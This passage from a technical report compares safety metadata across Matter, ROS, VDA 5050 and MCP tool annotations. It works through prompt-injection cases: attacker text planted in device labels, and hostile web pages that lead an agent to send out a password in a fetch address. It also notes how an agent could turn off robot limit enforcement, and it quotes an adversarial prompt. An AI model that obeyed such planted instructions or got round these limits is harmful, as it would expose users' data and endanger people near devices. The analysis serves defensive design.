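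The Lighting feature does help in one way, because it requires plugs to support `OnWithTimedOff`, a command that includes a time limit. The heater would then turn off even if the assistant never sent a command to turn it off or the network failed. But plain `On` still works, and the plug's description doesn't indicate that the timed command would be better. If the plug measures electricity, the software could use the readings to tell a lamp from a heater, but only once the appliance was running.

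### Putting warnings in labels

In *Proposal*, a 2026 post on Google's forum for Nest users, the developer Jang-woo suggested a possible remedy that uses two label fields Matter already has. `UserLabel` is text that a user or platform can change, and `FixedLabel` is text that the manufacturer sets and others can only read. The Alliance has not adopted the idea.

A longer version on Home Assistant's forum, *A Paradigm Shift in Matter IoT Development*, gives these entries for a heating device:

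```
purpose:  heating
risk:     high
auto-off: 300s
```

An assistant would read the labels before acting. It might refuse to leave a high-risk heater unattended, ask for extra authentication before unlocking a door, or make sure that an electric blanket turns off after a set time. Manufacturers could adopt the proposal immediately because it doesn't change the specification. The post also argues that labels would leave clearer records for investigating accidents.

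The proposal doesn't enforce the labels. A heater labelled `auto-off: 300s` will keep running after five minutes unless its firmware has its own timer. Making the field read-only prevents users and agents from changing it, but the manufacturer's text could still be wrong. Jang-woo later built a version for the ESP32-C6, a small chip for connected devices, in which the developer answers nine questions about each action and the software creates the Matter endpoint from the answers. Neither post contains test results, so there is no evidence yet on whether models respect the labels.

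The label also can't solve the problem of the two plugs. The proposal's first example is a smart plug labeled `usage:heater`, but the manufacturer of an ordinary plug can't know what customers will connect to it. The owner knows, but can only write to `UserLabel`, which is too easy to change for safety decisions, according to the proposal. `FixedLabel` makes much more sense for an electric blanket with built-in Matter, because the manufacturer knows what it heats.

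The vocabulary is also inconsistent. The two posts use three different labels for high-risk devices (`safety:high-risk`, `safety:critical` and `risk:high`) and three for heating devices (`usage:heater`, `category:heating` and `purpose:heating`). If one developer's examples vary this much, labels from different manufacturers would vary more. Companies would also have a reason to choose the more favorable value, as they did with P3P. The proposal doesn't specify a cautious default, so an assistant might treat a missing label as permission.

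Other objections came from the Home Assistant forum, where one reader pointed out that the Alliance controls the list of device types, so manufacturers would still have to fit their products into it. Another argued that a model should work with the home platform rather than with Matter, and that Home Assistant already lets owners describe their devices to an AI. The second objection is convincing for smart plugs, because the owner is the one who knows about the heater. But a description stored in one platform doesn't help an assistant that controls the same plug through another.

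The longer post also recommends reducing every action to a button or a switch, partly to save on certification. This could make the problem worse by removing the distinctions that device types do provide. More of the dangerous devices would then look like plain switches to an assistant that ignored the labels.

### The Device Context Protocol

*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, May 2026) instead introduces a new protocol for devices whose chips are too small to run MCP. A program called the Bridge sits between the language model and the device. It reads a manifest that lists each command's inputs, units and permitted ranges, and the *capability* (named permission) needed to use it. The manifest also records whether a command is idempotent and whether the device supports a dry run. The Bridge issues a signed, time-limited token for each session and rejects any call that needs a capability the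 token doesn't include.

There is no field for danger. But a heater's entry in Yang's format could look like this:

```yaml
- name: heat_for
  params:
    time: { type: duration, unit: s, range: [0, 1800] }
  capability: heater.run
  idempotent: false
  dry_run: true
```

The Bridge would reject a request to heat for two hours. If the assistant's token covered only `lamp.write`, the Bridge would reject every request to the heater. The manifest does distinguish the heater from the lamp, provided that whoever writes it knows what is connected. However, an assistant with the right token could keep requesting another half hour, because tokens don't limit how often it uses a command. Yang lists this as an open problem.

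Yang tested the checks on a smart lamp with three tools, for setting the brightness, changing a text label and rebooting. Five language models responded to 60 adversarial prompts, each tried three times, and produced 675 usable tool calls. Yang then ran these calls through the Bridge and through the equivalent checks for MCP:

- **Forbidden commands:** In one group of prompts, the models made 138 calls to reboot the lamp, which their tokens didn't allow. The Bridge rejected all of them, and the MCP checks rejected none.
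- **Prompt injection:** Here the prompts contained hostile instructions based on published attack templates. The Bridge rejected 125 of 160 calls (78%), and the MCP checks rejected two.
- **Bad numbers:** The Bridge rejected only 11% of calls in the out-of-range group and 6% in the unit-confusion group, mainly because the models had already corrected the values. Asked to set the brightness to 200, for example, they usually sent 100.

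The first result is solid but unsurprising, since a program that compares a command with a list of permissions should be right every time. The result also depends on the assistant not having permission to reboot the lamp. If the owner wanted the assistant to be able to do that, the same check would allow a malicious reboot.

The injection result depends more on how carefully someone wrote the manifest than on the protocol. In 153 of the 160 calls, the model put the attacker's text into the lamp's label. An early version of the Bridge had no limits on text and stopped only 30% of the injection calls in a smaller test. After Yang added limits on length and format, it stopped 50% of the same calls. MCP tools can declare such limits too, because they describe their inputs in JSON Schema, which supports them. The comparison therefore exaggerates the difference between the two protocols. A web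 API description with similar limits did exactly as well as the Bridge.

The checks added almost no delay. With them, a command and its reply took a median of 15.60 milliseconds, compared with 15.59 for a simple format without checks on the same chip. This supports checking every call, although the study covered only one harmless lamp and none of the leading American models.

The main weakness is that only the Bridge enforces the rules. Devices treat every message they receive as approved by the Bridge, so anyone who can send messages directly to a device can ignore the manifest. Checking a signature on each message is optional, but Yang recommends it for shared connections. Yang accepted this weakness to keep devices cheap, and contrasts this design with Matter, whose devices do much of their own security checking.

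### What certification covers

A manufacturer that wants to sell a device as Matter-certified has to have it tested against the specification. According to *Data model XML files*, the documentation for the machine-readable copy of the specification used in these tests, the test software reads which version of Matter the device follows, then compares the device with the rules for that version. A tester can therefore check that a cooktop has the OffOnly feature and no `On` command. But the tests can't require a product that follows version 1.5 to have the new alarm field for being unmounted.

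The Alliance also maintains a public database of certified products, the Distributed Compliance Ledger, which controllers can consult when someone adds a device. An entry shows that a product has passed certification, but not how dangerous the product is.

Certification would probably not check whether a label such as `risk: high` is true, because Matter defines the label field but not the meaning of "risk". A test could still check the text's length. The forum post presents leaving certification unchanged as an advantage of the labels, but this also means that a heater labeled `risk: low` could be certified.

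The Alliance could make some labels testable by defining them. A laboratory could check `auto-off: 300s` with a stopwatch and confirm that an electric blanket produces heat. It couldn't check what people will connect to a smart plug, and it would need an agreed threshold to judge whether a risk is "high".

### Ways around Matter's fields

Matter's fields apply only to commands that arrive through Matter. Many devices also work with the manufacturer's own app and cloud service, which the Alliance encourages. In its announcement of Matter 1.5, quoted in *Matter 1.5 Brings Camera Support, a New "Closures" Category, and More*, the Alliance assured camera makers they could still "innovate through their own apps and services". An assistant connected to the manufacturer's cloud may have different commands and receive none of Matter's fields.

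This affects even OffOnly, which restricts only commands received through the On/Off cluster. A manufacturer could in principle build a cooktop that rejects `On` over Matter but starts from its own app. Matter can't prevent this, though local law might forbid it and EU product rules apply however the command arrives.

The Alliance's separate security program is starting to cover more of these routes. Version 1.1 of the program extends certification from individual devices to apps, gateways and remote processes, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *ADT and Telink Join the Alliance Board* (2026). This should make it harder for outsiders to break in, but it doesn't determine what an authorized assistant may do.

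In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could operate devices in a home without breaking in, by putting hostile text in material that the owner's AI assistant read. The resulting commands looked legitimate to the devices because they came from the owner's assistant. A risk label offers little protection against this attack because it relies on the judgment of a model that the attacker is already steering. A platform that read the label itself and asked the owner for approval would offer better protection.

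An attacker could also use editable labels to pass instructions to AI assistants. In Yang's test, 35 pieces of hostile text got past the Bridge's checks on the lamp's label. If another assistant later read that label, it would read the attacker's instructions too. The proposal to describe devices in `UserLabel` carries the same risk, because anything with permission to edit the label could leave instructions there.

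The simplest way around OffOnly extends the two-plug example. If someone leaves a portable hot plate switched on and connects it to a smart plug, an assistant can start it with the same `On` command it uses for a lamp. Matter's rules for cooktops don't apply because the only Matter device involved is the plug. A thermal cutoff inside the hot plate would still work, whichever app, cloud service or assistant switched on the power.

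## ROS and VDA 5050: safety information in robot interfaces

Industrial robots usually have safety hardware that works whatever the software requests, like the hot plate's thermal cutoff. The messages that software sends to robots contain little safety information. The standard velocity command in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of open-source libraries and tools, is just six numbers. VDA 5050, a German recommendation for connecting fleet software to mobile robots in factories and warehouses, has safety fields, but they only report what the robot's own safety system has detected.

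### Topics, services and actions

A robot that uses ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, runs many small programs called nodes, such as one for the camera and another for the wheels. *OpenRUA* (2026), which describes language models operating robots through ordinary ROS tools, explains the three ways nodes communicate:

- A *topic* is a named channel. Some nodes publish messages to it, such as sensor readings or velocity commands, and others subscribe.
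- A *service* returns a response to a request, such as which joint angles would bring a robot's hand to a given point.
- An *action* carries out a longer task, such as moving an arm along a path. It sends progress reports, and the requester can cancel it.

The type of interface therefore gives an agent a little information about whether it can stop what it starts. *Nautilus* (2026), a robot-learning platform, uses an action for a long-running task but a service to change how stiffly an arm resists being pushed. The change takes effect in one call, with no built-in way to cancel it.

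Developers define the messages in text files (`.msg`, `.srv` or `.action`) that list each field's name and type. A comment can explain what a field means, but ROS doesn't check values against comments.

### A velocity command

Many wheeled robots accept a message type called `Twist`, usually on a topic named `/cmd_vel`. A typical command looks like this:

```yaml
linear:  {x: 0.5, y: 0.0, z: 0.0}
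angular: {x: 0.0, y: 0.0, z: 0.3}
```

By convention, this command means that the robot should move forward at 0.5 meters per second while turning left at 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) per second. In an older release of ROS, the message definition contains only two groups of three decimal numbers and a comment saying that they express velocity. It has no field for the unit, the maximum speed, how long the command applies or whether anyone is standing in front of the robot.

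### When units depend on convention

*Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) tests how well developers follow the unit conventions. The paper's tool takes the conventional units of standard ROS messages, follows the values through a program and flags operations such as adding meters to meters per second. It was run on 213 open-source systems totaling more than 900,000 lines of code and found inconsistencies in 11% of them. In one class of high-confidence reports, 87% were correct.

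The same team also ran the tool on 3,484 ROS code repositories and found inconsistencies in 6% of them. `Twist` accounted for 41% of the inconsistent message use. Some developers, for example, used the field for a robot's turning speed to store the direction it was facing. Both rates probably miss many cases, because the tool can't infer a unit for every variable.

However, *Is it a Bug?*, by Canelas, Tabor and colleagues, examined the output of a later tool that had reported 180 mismatches, and found that only a minority were ordinary programming errors and many were deliberate. For example, software for a robot with two drive wheels routinely subtracts turning speed from forward speed to work out how fast each wheel should go. This breaks the rules for combining units, but the robot drives correctly.

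Two of their examples are more worrying. In one, a typing mistake put the *change* in a robot's heading where the turning speed belonged. If the program updated ten times a second, it would report a tenth of the true turning speed, and software relying on the report could turn the robot much too sharply. In the other, a developer used a single variable, `max_velocity`, to cap both forward and turning speed at 0.1. Someone who later raised it to 1.0 to let the robot drive faster would also let it turn at 57 degrees per second.

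Directions rely on convention too. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) checked whether 180 ROS projects were consistent in their use of coordinate frames, including which way a sensor's x-axis points. It reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 were real.

Adding a unit field to `Twist` would have prevented only some of these errors. It would help a receiver that uses radians reject a value labeled in degrees. But if a developer put a heading into the turning-speed field, the message would probably mislabel it as "radians per second".

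### Limits in the robot's description

ROS keeps a robot's physical limits in a separate file. The Unified Robot Description Format (URDF) describes the robot's rigid parts and the joints between them. *joint limits interface*, a guide to an earlier ROS control library, gives these sample values for a joint:

```xml
<limit velocity="5.0" effort="10.0" lower="0.0" upper="1.0" />
<safety_controller soft_lower_limit="0.1" soft_upper_limit="0.9"
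                   k_velocity="10" k_position="100" />
```

If this joint rotates, it can turn from 0 to 1 radian at up to 5 radians per second, with a torque of up to 10 newton-meters. The `safety_controller` element adds soft limits, so the joint slows before reaching the end of its travel. According to ROS's *Class JointSafety*, the joint starts to slow at the soft limit minus the maximum speed divided by `k_position`. Here that is 0.9 − 5/100, or 0.85 radians.

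ROS's documentation calls `safety_controller` "very much PR2 specific". On the PR2, an early research robot, the software reduced any excessive force command to the limit and applied a braking force to any joint that moved too fast, according to *Joint Safety Limits Explained*. On other robots, its limits had an effect only if someone had written software to apply them.

For years, the standard ROS 2 software often didn't apply joint limits. In July 2022 a developer asked how to enforce them in ros2_control, the framework that connects ROS 2 controllers to motors. AndyZe (2022) replied that its trajectory controller "doesn't enforce joint limits at all right now", and that MoveIt, a separate motion planner, obeyed them instead. Software that sent a path directly to the controller would have bypassed the limits.

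The change log of ros2_control shows that developers added plugins for enforcing URDF limits in January 2025. The framework now reads the old soft limits too, according to ros2_control's *joint_limits::SoftJointLimits Struct Reference*. In the newest version, described in ros2_control's *Controller Manager*, the `enforce_command_limits` setting is on by default and reduces any excessive command to the permitted value. The setting is off by default in Jazzy, an older release that is still supported, so the limits in the same URDF file are enforced in the newest version but are only hints in Jazzy, unless someone changes the default. A developer can also switch off the limits for a single joint, according to ros2_control's guide to joint limiting.

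An agent can't easily turn off enforcement once the robot is running, because the setting is read-only and ros2_control doesn't yet support loading a new robot description while it runs. But an agent with administrative access to the robot's computer could restart the software with enforcement turned off.

### Access policies and safety hardware

SROS2, the security toolset for ROS 2, lets an administrator write a policy listing the topics each node may publish or subscribe to and the services and actions it may use. The tools turn the policy into a signed permissions file, and the communication layer blocks anything the file doesn't allow. Security is off by default, so someone has to set it up.

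A policy controls access by name and doesn't check values. It can stop an agent from publishing to `/cmd_vel`, but if it allows publishing, it allows a speed of 20 as well as a speed of 0.2.

The most dependable limits are outside ROS. ISO 10218 sets safety requirements for industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 sets them for driverless trucks. On a typical driverless truck, a laser scanner monitors a *protective field*, the area in front of the truck that must stay clear. If someone steps into it, a safety-rated controller stops the truck without input from the navigation software.

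| Where the limit is | Can an agent read it? | Can an agent get around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint limits in the URDF | Yes, if it can access the description | Yes, unless other software enforces them |
| SROS2 policy | Only if it can open the permissions file | Not without the administrator's signing key |
| Safety-rated hardware | Only what the robot reports | Not through ROS messages |

Some researchers build a separate safety system in software. *Safe-ROS* (2025) adds a small program whose only rule is that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 centimeters. Its developers chose a programming language whose programs they can check mathematically against a requirement. But such a proof doesn't show that the robot can brake in time. To stop within 5 centimeters, a robot moving at one meter per second would have to slow down at about 10 m/s², roughly the rate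 at which a falling object speeds up.

The program also reads distances from an ordinary ROS topic, `/scan`, which carried simulated data in the tests. Without access control, another node could publish false readings there. A scanner wired directly to a safety controller doesn't have this weakness.

### VDA 5050's safety state

VDA 5050 lets one fleet control system direct robots from several manufacturers. VDA, the German car industry's association, publishes it together with the engineering association VDMA. VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 in April, the first version to cover key features of robots that plan their own routes.

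Fleet control sends each robot an order, which is a route made up of points and the paths between them. The robot reports its state as it drives. Part of a report might look like this:

```json
"safetyState": {
  "activeEmergencyStop": "NONE",
  "fieldViolation": true
}
```

The first field can also be `MANUAL`, which means someone has to acknowledge the emergency stop at the robot, or `REMOTE`, which means someone has to acknowledge a facility-wide stop from elsewhere. The second field means a laser scanner or bumper has detected something in the robot's protective field. An agent managing a fleet could use these fields to send other robots around the blockage or call a technician.

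The robot doesn't need the message to stop, so the fields are not a safety function. When someone steps in front of the robot, its scanner and safety controller act first, and the robot reports the event afterward. The current text, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), excludes safety requirements from its scope and rules out its use as a safety standard. The OPC Foundation similarly limits its robot safety state to providing information.

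The delivery rules also make the reports unsuitable for protecting people. Robots send state messages on a "best effort" basis, so a report can be lost and never resent. A robot that loses its connection keeps driving to the last point that fleet control has released, whereas in OPC UA Safety a missing message stops the machine. Continuing to drive is reasonable for a truck whose scanner still works, but fleet control can't count on stopping a robot by ceasing to send it messages.

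A `fieldViolation` value of `false` means only that nothing is inside the protective field, and someone could be standing just outside it. Manufacturers may also define differently shaped fields for different speeds, so a person standing in the same spot relative to the robot could be outside the field when it moves slowly but inside when it moves fast.

VDA 5050 is stricter in other places. Before entering certain zones, a robot must ask fleet control for permission, and if no answer arrives in time, it must act as if permission was refused. A robot that can't process an optional field in an order must reject the order and report an error, whereas browsers skipped P3P codes they didn't recognize. However, these rules restrain the robot rather than fleet control, and an agent running the fleet software would itself grant the permission.

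Each robot also publishes a factsheet with its maximum speed and acceleration, including lower limits for particular loads. For every action, such as picking up a pallet, the factsheet indicates whether fleet control can pause or cancel it. If an action isn't cancellable, the robot finishes it even after fleet control cancels the order. The cancellation field would probably help an agent more than any other in VDA 5050, because an agent should know before it starts an action whether it can stop it. A laboratory could test whether the field is accurate by sending a cancellation halfway through an action.

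### Language models that drive ROS robots

Developers have connected language models to ROS in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the robot the model can access. *LEO-RobotAgent* (2025) runs the model inside a ROS node and uses topics for conversation, robot control and feedback from tools. OpenRUA gives an agent the same command-line tools that human developers use, so it can list the robot's topics, inspect message types and send commands without an agent-specific interface. Units and coordinate frames are described in the written documentation, so the agent has to read and apply the conventions that human developers often got wrong.

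*AgentRob* (2026) gives the model a short list of actions instead. Its agents connect through an MCP server, and a controller translates commands for each robot. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, has four actions: move, wave hello, make a heart gesture and do a backflip. The G1, a humanoid, has only the first two. Leaving an action off the list keeps the model from using it, as long as the model has no other route to the robot. But the action names alone don't indicate that a backflip needs far more clear space than a wave.

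Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, both told models a robot's limits and enforced them. Their software connects a language model to ROS 2 through eight tools, such as publishing to a topic or setting a navigation goal. It finds the robot's available topics, services and actions and lists them in the model's instructions, along with maximum speeds of 1.0 meter per second and 1.5 radians per second. The model can use only the interfaces on a separate list of permitted ones. Before each call, a validator checks the call against that list and checks the speed of any direct velocity command. If it blocks a call, it returns the reason so that the model can try something else. A separate emergency stop works whatever the agent does.

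The team measured the effect of showing the limits. They used a small wheeled robot, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and ten prompts designed to provoke unsafe behavior, such as "Maximum speed, no limits", each tried ten times. They ran the same test with ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both frameworks enforced the limits throughout, and only what the model could see changed:

| Framework | Limits visible to the model | Prompts that led to a blocked action | Ordinary tasks completed |
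|---|---|---|---|
| ROSA | No | 22% | 73.0% |
| ROSA | Yes | 14% | 75.5% |
| ROSClaw | No | 12% | 82.5% |
| ROSClaw | Yes | 9% | 84.0% |

Cardenas and colleagues conclude that showing limits directly affects safety behavior. Their results support this only weakly. Each percentage of blocked prompts comes from 100 trials, and a simple calculation suggests that if showing the limits had no effect, a gap as large as ROSA's would appear by chance about one time in seven. The version of ROSA that showed the limits also listed the permitted interfaces, so the speed limits may not account for the whole improvement. Even when GPT-5.2 could see the limits, it tried to break them in roughly one prompt in ten.

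Differences between models were much larger. With the limits visible in ROSClaw, 9% of prompts led to a blocked action with GPT-5.2, 14% with Claude Opus 4.6, 31% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% with Llama 4 Maverick. All four are early-2026 models, and newer ones may behave differently. But swapping one model for another could more than quadruple the number of attempts at blocked actions without any change to the robot.

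The validator blocked every out-of-policy action by definition, because the team counted an attempt as out of policy only if the validator blocked it. The count therefore couldn't include a dangerous action that the validator allowed. Driving slowly into someone's legs, for instance, would comply with both speed limits. An optional guard can block forward motion when the robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle within 35 centimeters, but Cardenas and colleagues say that collision avoidance in general needs additional layers. When the model sets a navigation goal instead of a speed, ROSClaw checks only that the model is allowed to use that interface, and leaves the driving speed to the navigation software.

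Blocking commands can also leave a model stuck in a loop. In 19% of failed tasks, the model kept sending the same blocked command. ROSClaw had no automatic way to break such a loop, although the team plans to add one.

### Should messages carry limits?

A maximum-speed field in `Twist` would be almost useless for restraining an agent, because the agent fills in the message and would be setting its own limit. Adding the field would also require changes to the many existing programs that use `Twist`. The maximum belongs in something the robot publishes, such as a URDF file or a VDA 5050 factsheet, where the agent can read it before planning.

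Publishing limits is still worthwhile because an agent can use them to plan. The ROSClaw results are weak evidence, but the agent completed slightly more tasks in both frameworks when limits were visible, so they give no sign that visible limits make an agent less useful.

The limits that protect people must be in a layer below any software the agent can change, as a truck's protective scanner is. But the scanner can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box, so it stops for both, and it can't detect that the arm on top of the truck is holding a pot of boiling water. An agent might have that information and choose to move slowly, which is a good reason to give agents more information, but not to rely on them to protect people.

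The published limit also needs to match the enforced one. The newest ros2_control handles this sensibly by enforcing the limits from the same URDF file that an agent can read. The older control library let developers override URDF values in a second file, so an agent could plan for 5 radians per second while the robot enforced 2. That mismatch would only make the arm slower than the agent expected. With Jazzy's default settings, however, the agent could read a limit of 5 and reasonably assume that the robot would never exceed it, although ros2_control would do nothing to stop a faster command.

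## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol: design and dispute

Vendors fill in the tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and nothing in the protocol checks them against the tool's behavior. Unlike the joint limits in the newest version of ros2_control, these annotations are not tied to what the software enforces. MCP's developers knew this when they added them in 2025, and they disagreed about how useful the annotations would be.

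### Four hints and their defaults

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the original proposal, according to Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*. The annotations became part of the protocol in its version of March 26, 2025. Four of them describe behavior:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them | true |
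| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems, such as the internet | true |

The second and third matter only for tools that aren't read-only. A fifth annotation, `title`, is a display name.

A travel company's tool for booking hotels could have this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "book_hotel",
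  "description": "Reserve a room and charge the guest's card",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "hotel_id": { "type": "string" },
      "nights": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["hotel_id", "nights"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "title": "Book a hotel",
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
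    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

These values are all defensible. Booking a room changes something, a second call books a second room, and the hotel is an outside party. `destructiveHint` is false because the definition contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and a booking adds a reservation. But a host that warned users only about destructive tools would let this one charge their cards without asking, even though the vendor had filled in every field honestly.

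### What a host could do with each hint

If a tool is read-only, the host can skip the approval step and run several such calls at once. Before a destructive call, it can show the user what the call would affect, such as a list of the files the agent is about to delete.

`idempotentHint` matters when a reply gets lost. The July 2026 version of MCP removed the mechanism for resuming a broken reply, so a dropped connection now loses the request. The Model Context Protocol changelog requires the client to send it again as a new request with a new ID, and makes no exception for tools like `book_hotel`, where the first request may already have reserved a room. The server can't recognize the repeat by its ID. A careful host would therefore resend the request automatically only if the tool is idempotent, and otherwise check for an existing booking or ask the user.

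`openWorldHint` is also useful after a call, because text from outside may contain hostile instructions. The host can inspect the result more closely and require approval for more of the agent's later actions. Vendors define "outside" differently depending on where the server runs, so it can mean anything beyond the user's computer or anything beyond the company's network.

### Whether to believe the vendor

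While reviewing Hosmer's proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information "if it could be trusted, would be very useful", but wondered what a client could do with a flag that couldn't be trusted. Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the protocol's blog, quotes the exchange.

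Hosmer's rule has less of a downside than it seems to, because a host that ignores a tool's annotations falls back on the cautious defaults. The host loses only the reassuring values, which are the ones a dishonest vendor would fake.

The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's C# documentation, is closer to Hosmer's position. It advises that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

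Hungerford and colleagues consider a tool's title useful even when it comes from an untrusted server, because the worst result is a bad display name. Hosmer's view is more convincing if the host shows the title when it asks for approval, because many people would approve a tool called "Tidy up old drafts" that wiped the whole folder.

The compromise leaves the host to decide which servers to trust. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most clients trust any server that has been installed. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a stricter approach based on *attestations*, which are signed statements that something is true. The project grew out of an attempt to let one company's agent safely use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Metere objects that MCP standardizes the messages but gives a host no way to know which servers, or which of their tools, it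 may use. Signatures would help a host detect impostors, but a signature proves only who vouched for a server, not that the server's annotations are accurate.

### The maintainers' five questions

By March 2026, contributors had submitted five proposals for more annotations. Hungerford and colleagues responded by setting out what hints can achieve. A host can use them to prompt for approval or feed them into a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". The hints needn't be perfectly reliable if the engine checks them against other information. A company can also rely more on hints from servers it runs itself than on hints from a server from the internet.

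The hints in tool annotations can't stop a dishonest server or make a model resist hostile instructions. Hungerford and colleagues recommend network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment for running software) to anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

They suggest asking five questions about any new annotation:

1. What would a client do differently because of it?
2. Is it useful if the client doesn't trust the server?
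3. Could a vendor put the information in `_meta`, the place for private fields, instead?
4. Does it help a client judge combinations of tools?
5. Is it a hint or a contract?

A contract here means a field that is useful only if it is true. It belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it, such as the login permissions or the environment where the tool runs.

`reversibleHint`, which Dumbris lists among the fields suggested in a March 2026 discussion, would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. It easily passes the first question, because a host could allow a move to the trash and ask before a permanent deletion. It does badly on the second and fifth, because a host that skips approval based on an incorrect value loses the user's files. A vendor could offer better evidence by including a tool that restores deleted files, which the host could test on an unimportant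 file.

### Harmless tools in a dangerous combination

The fourth question comes from a problem that the developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in a web page or an email, so an attacker who controls some of the text an agent reads can get it to send out private data.

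Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. Hungerford and colleagues point out that the code tool was the crucial part and would have been just as dangerous built into the host. MCP contributes by making such sets easy to assemble, since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

Two tools that are both truthfully marked read-only can be enough:

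| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `openWorldHint` | Reads private data | Reads untrusted text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_notes` | true | false | Yes | No | No |
| `fetch_page` | true | true | No | Yes | Yes, in the page's address |

Suppose a host runs read-only tools without asking the user. A hostile web page contains instructions for the agent to open the user's notes, find a password, and fetch a page on the attacker's site with the password at the end of the address. Neither the notes tool nor the fetch tool changes anything, but the attacker can read the password in the site's request log.

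The existing hints describe this combination poorly. No annotation marks private data, and Dumbris objects that `openWorldHint` combines two different risks, reading untrusted material and sending data out. A host could still apply a crude rule by asking the user before any open-world call once the agent has used a closed-world tool. This would catch the theft but also interrupt a great many harmless requests.

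A leak doesn't require an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use several MCP servers and describes how an agent that faithfully does its job can carry passwords and other credentials from one system into another. Each permission to read or write is harmless alone, but the task can connect them in a way that causes a leak.

### Marking data as well as tools

SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, addresses combinations directly. It grew out of gaps that the two companies found while running MCP in production. It would let a server annotate the *results* of a call, including how sensitive the data is, whether it is private, where it came from and whether it shows signs of malicious activity. If a search returned a mixture, each item could have its own annotations.

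The marks would then accumulate as the agent works. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, and a yes-or-no mark stays on once any result has switched it on:

| Agent's action | Marks on the result | Marks on the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a public web page | Open-world | Open-world |
| Reads a payroll record | Private, high sensitivity | Open-world, private, high sensitivity |
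| Reads the lunch menu | Low sensitivity | Open-world, private, high sensitivity |

If the agent then tries to send an email, the host can block it or ask the user. This is much more precise than the crude rule, because reading only the lunch menu would not trigger a warning. But the marks last for the whole session, so after the agent has opened one payroll record, even its lunch order would require approval. The user can avoid this only by starting a new session and losing the context of the old one.

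gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, objects that the server still fills in the new fields, so a vendor that lies about its tools can lie about its data just as easily. This is correct, but the accumulation rule limits the damage somewhat. A dishonest server could hide the sensitivity of its own data, but it could not remove the marks that an honest payroll server had already put on the session. The host would still ask before sending anything to the dishonest server, as long as it didn't rely on that server's own description of where the data would go.

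Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, posting as kapil8811, submitted trial software in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes a simulated clinic with eight annotated tools. Its annotation vocabulary also has categories for health, financial and login data, and a field for how severe a tool's outcome could be.

### Asking about one particular call

Morrow's other proposal, *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), deals with tools that do several things. It gives the example of a tool called `manage_files` that can both read and delete. The tool's annotations have to cover the worst case, so the vendor must mark it destructive, and the host then asks for approval even when the agent is only reading. Users get tired of these prompts, and some models avoid tools that look dangerous.

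Under the proposal, the host would send a `tools/resolve` request with the agent's intended inputs before calling the tool. The server would reply that the call is read-only if the action is "read", while the worst-case warning would still apply if it is "delete". A host that doesn't support the new request would keep using the ordinary annotations.

The server returns the tool's whole definition so that later versions could add other information about the call, such as its cost or the permissions it needs. Morrow has a use for this at GitHub, whose server has to request access to all of a user's repositories even if the user wants to read only public ones. But another contributor, Connor Peet of Microsoft, noticed that the returned definition could include different rules for the tool's inputs, which could make the inputs the host had just sent invalid.

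The mechanism would suit tools with a short list of actions. It would help much less with a tool that runs arbitrary code, because the server would have to predict what the code does. For `manage_files`, gyorgy recommends a simpler remedy in the meantime. The vendor can split it into separate tools for reading, listing and deleting, each with accurate annotations. This takes a few more tool definitions but no change to the protocol, so the case for SEP-1862 rests mainly on tools that would be awkward to split.

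### Broader labels, or a program that blocks

SEP-1984, from a contributor who uses the name sambhav, proposes a comprehensive set of annotations for corporate governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, commented on an early draft that it wasn't clear "exactly how a client would behave differently" with these annotations. The objection applies to any long list of labels. Every extra field gives vendors more work and more chances to make mistakes, and it protects nobody until a host has a rule for it.

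Support for richer annotations comes mainly from large companies. Hungerford and colleagues describe two camps. One wants a much larger annotation vocabulary for corporate use. The other builds highly autonomous agents, finds approval steps a nuisance and prefers sandboxes.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, is working on a proposal for *interceptors*, programs that would examine MCP messages in transit and come closer to enforcing limits than annotations do. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Building Trust Into the Protocol* describes two kinds. One can block a message that breaks a policy, and the other can alter a message, for instance by removing confidential information. An interceptor could use annotations, but it could also inspect the message's contents, so it wouldn't depend entirely on the vendor's labels.

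### Where the proposals stand

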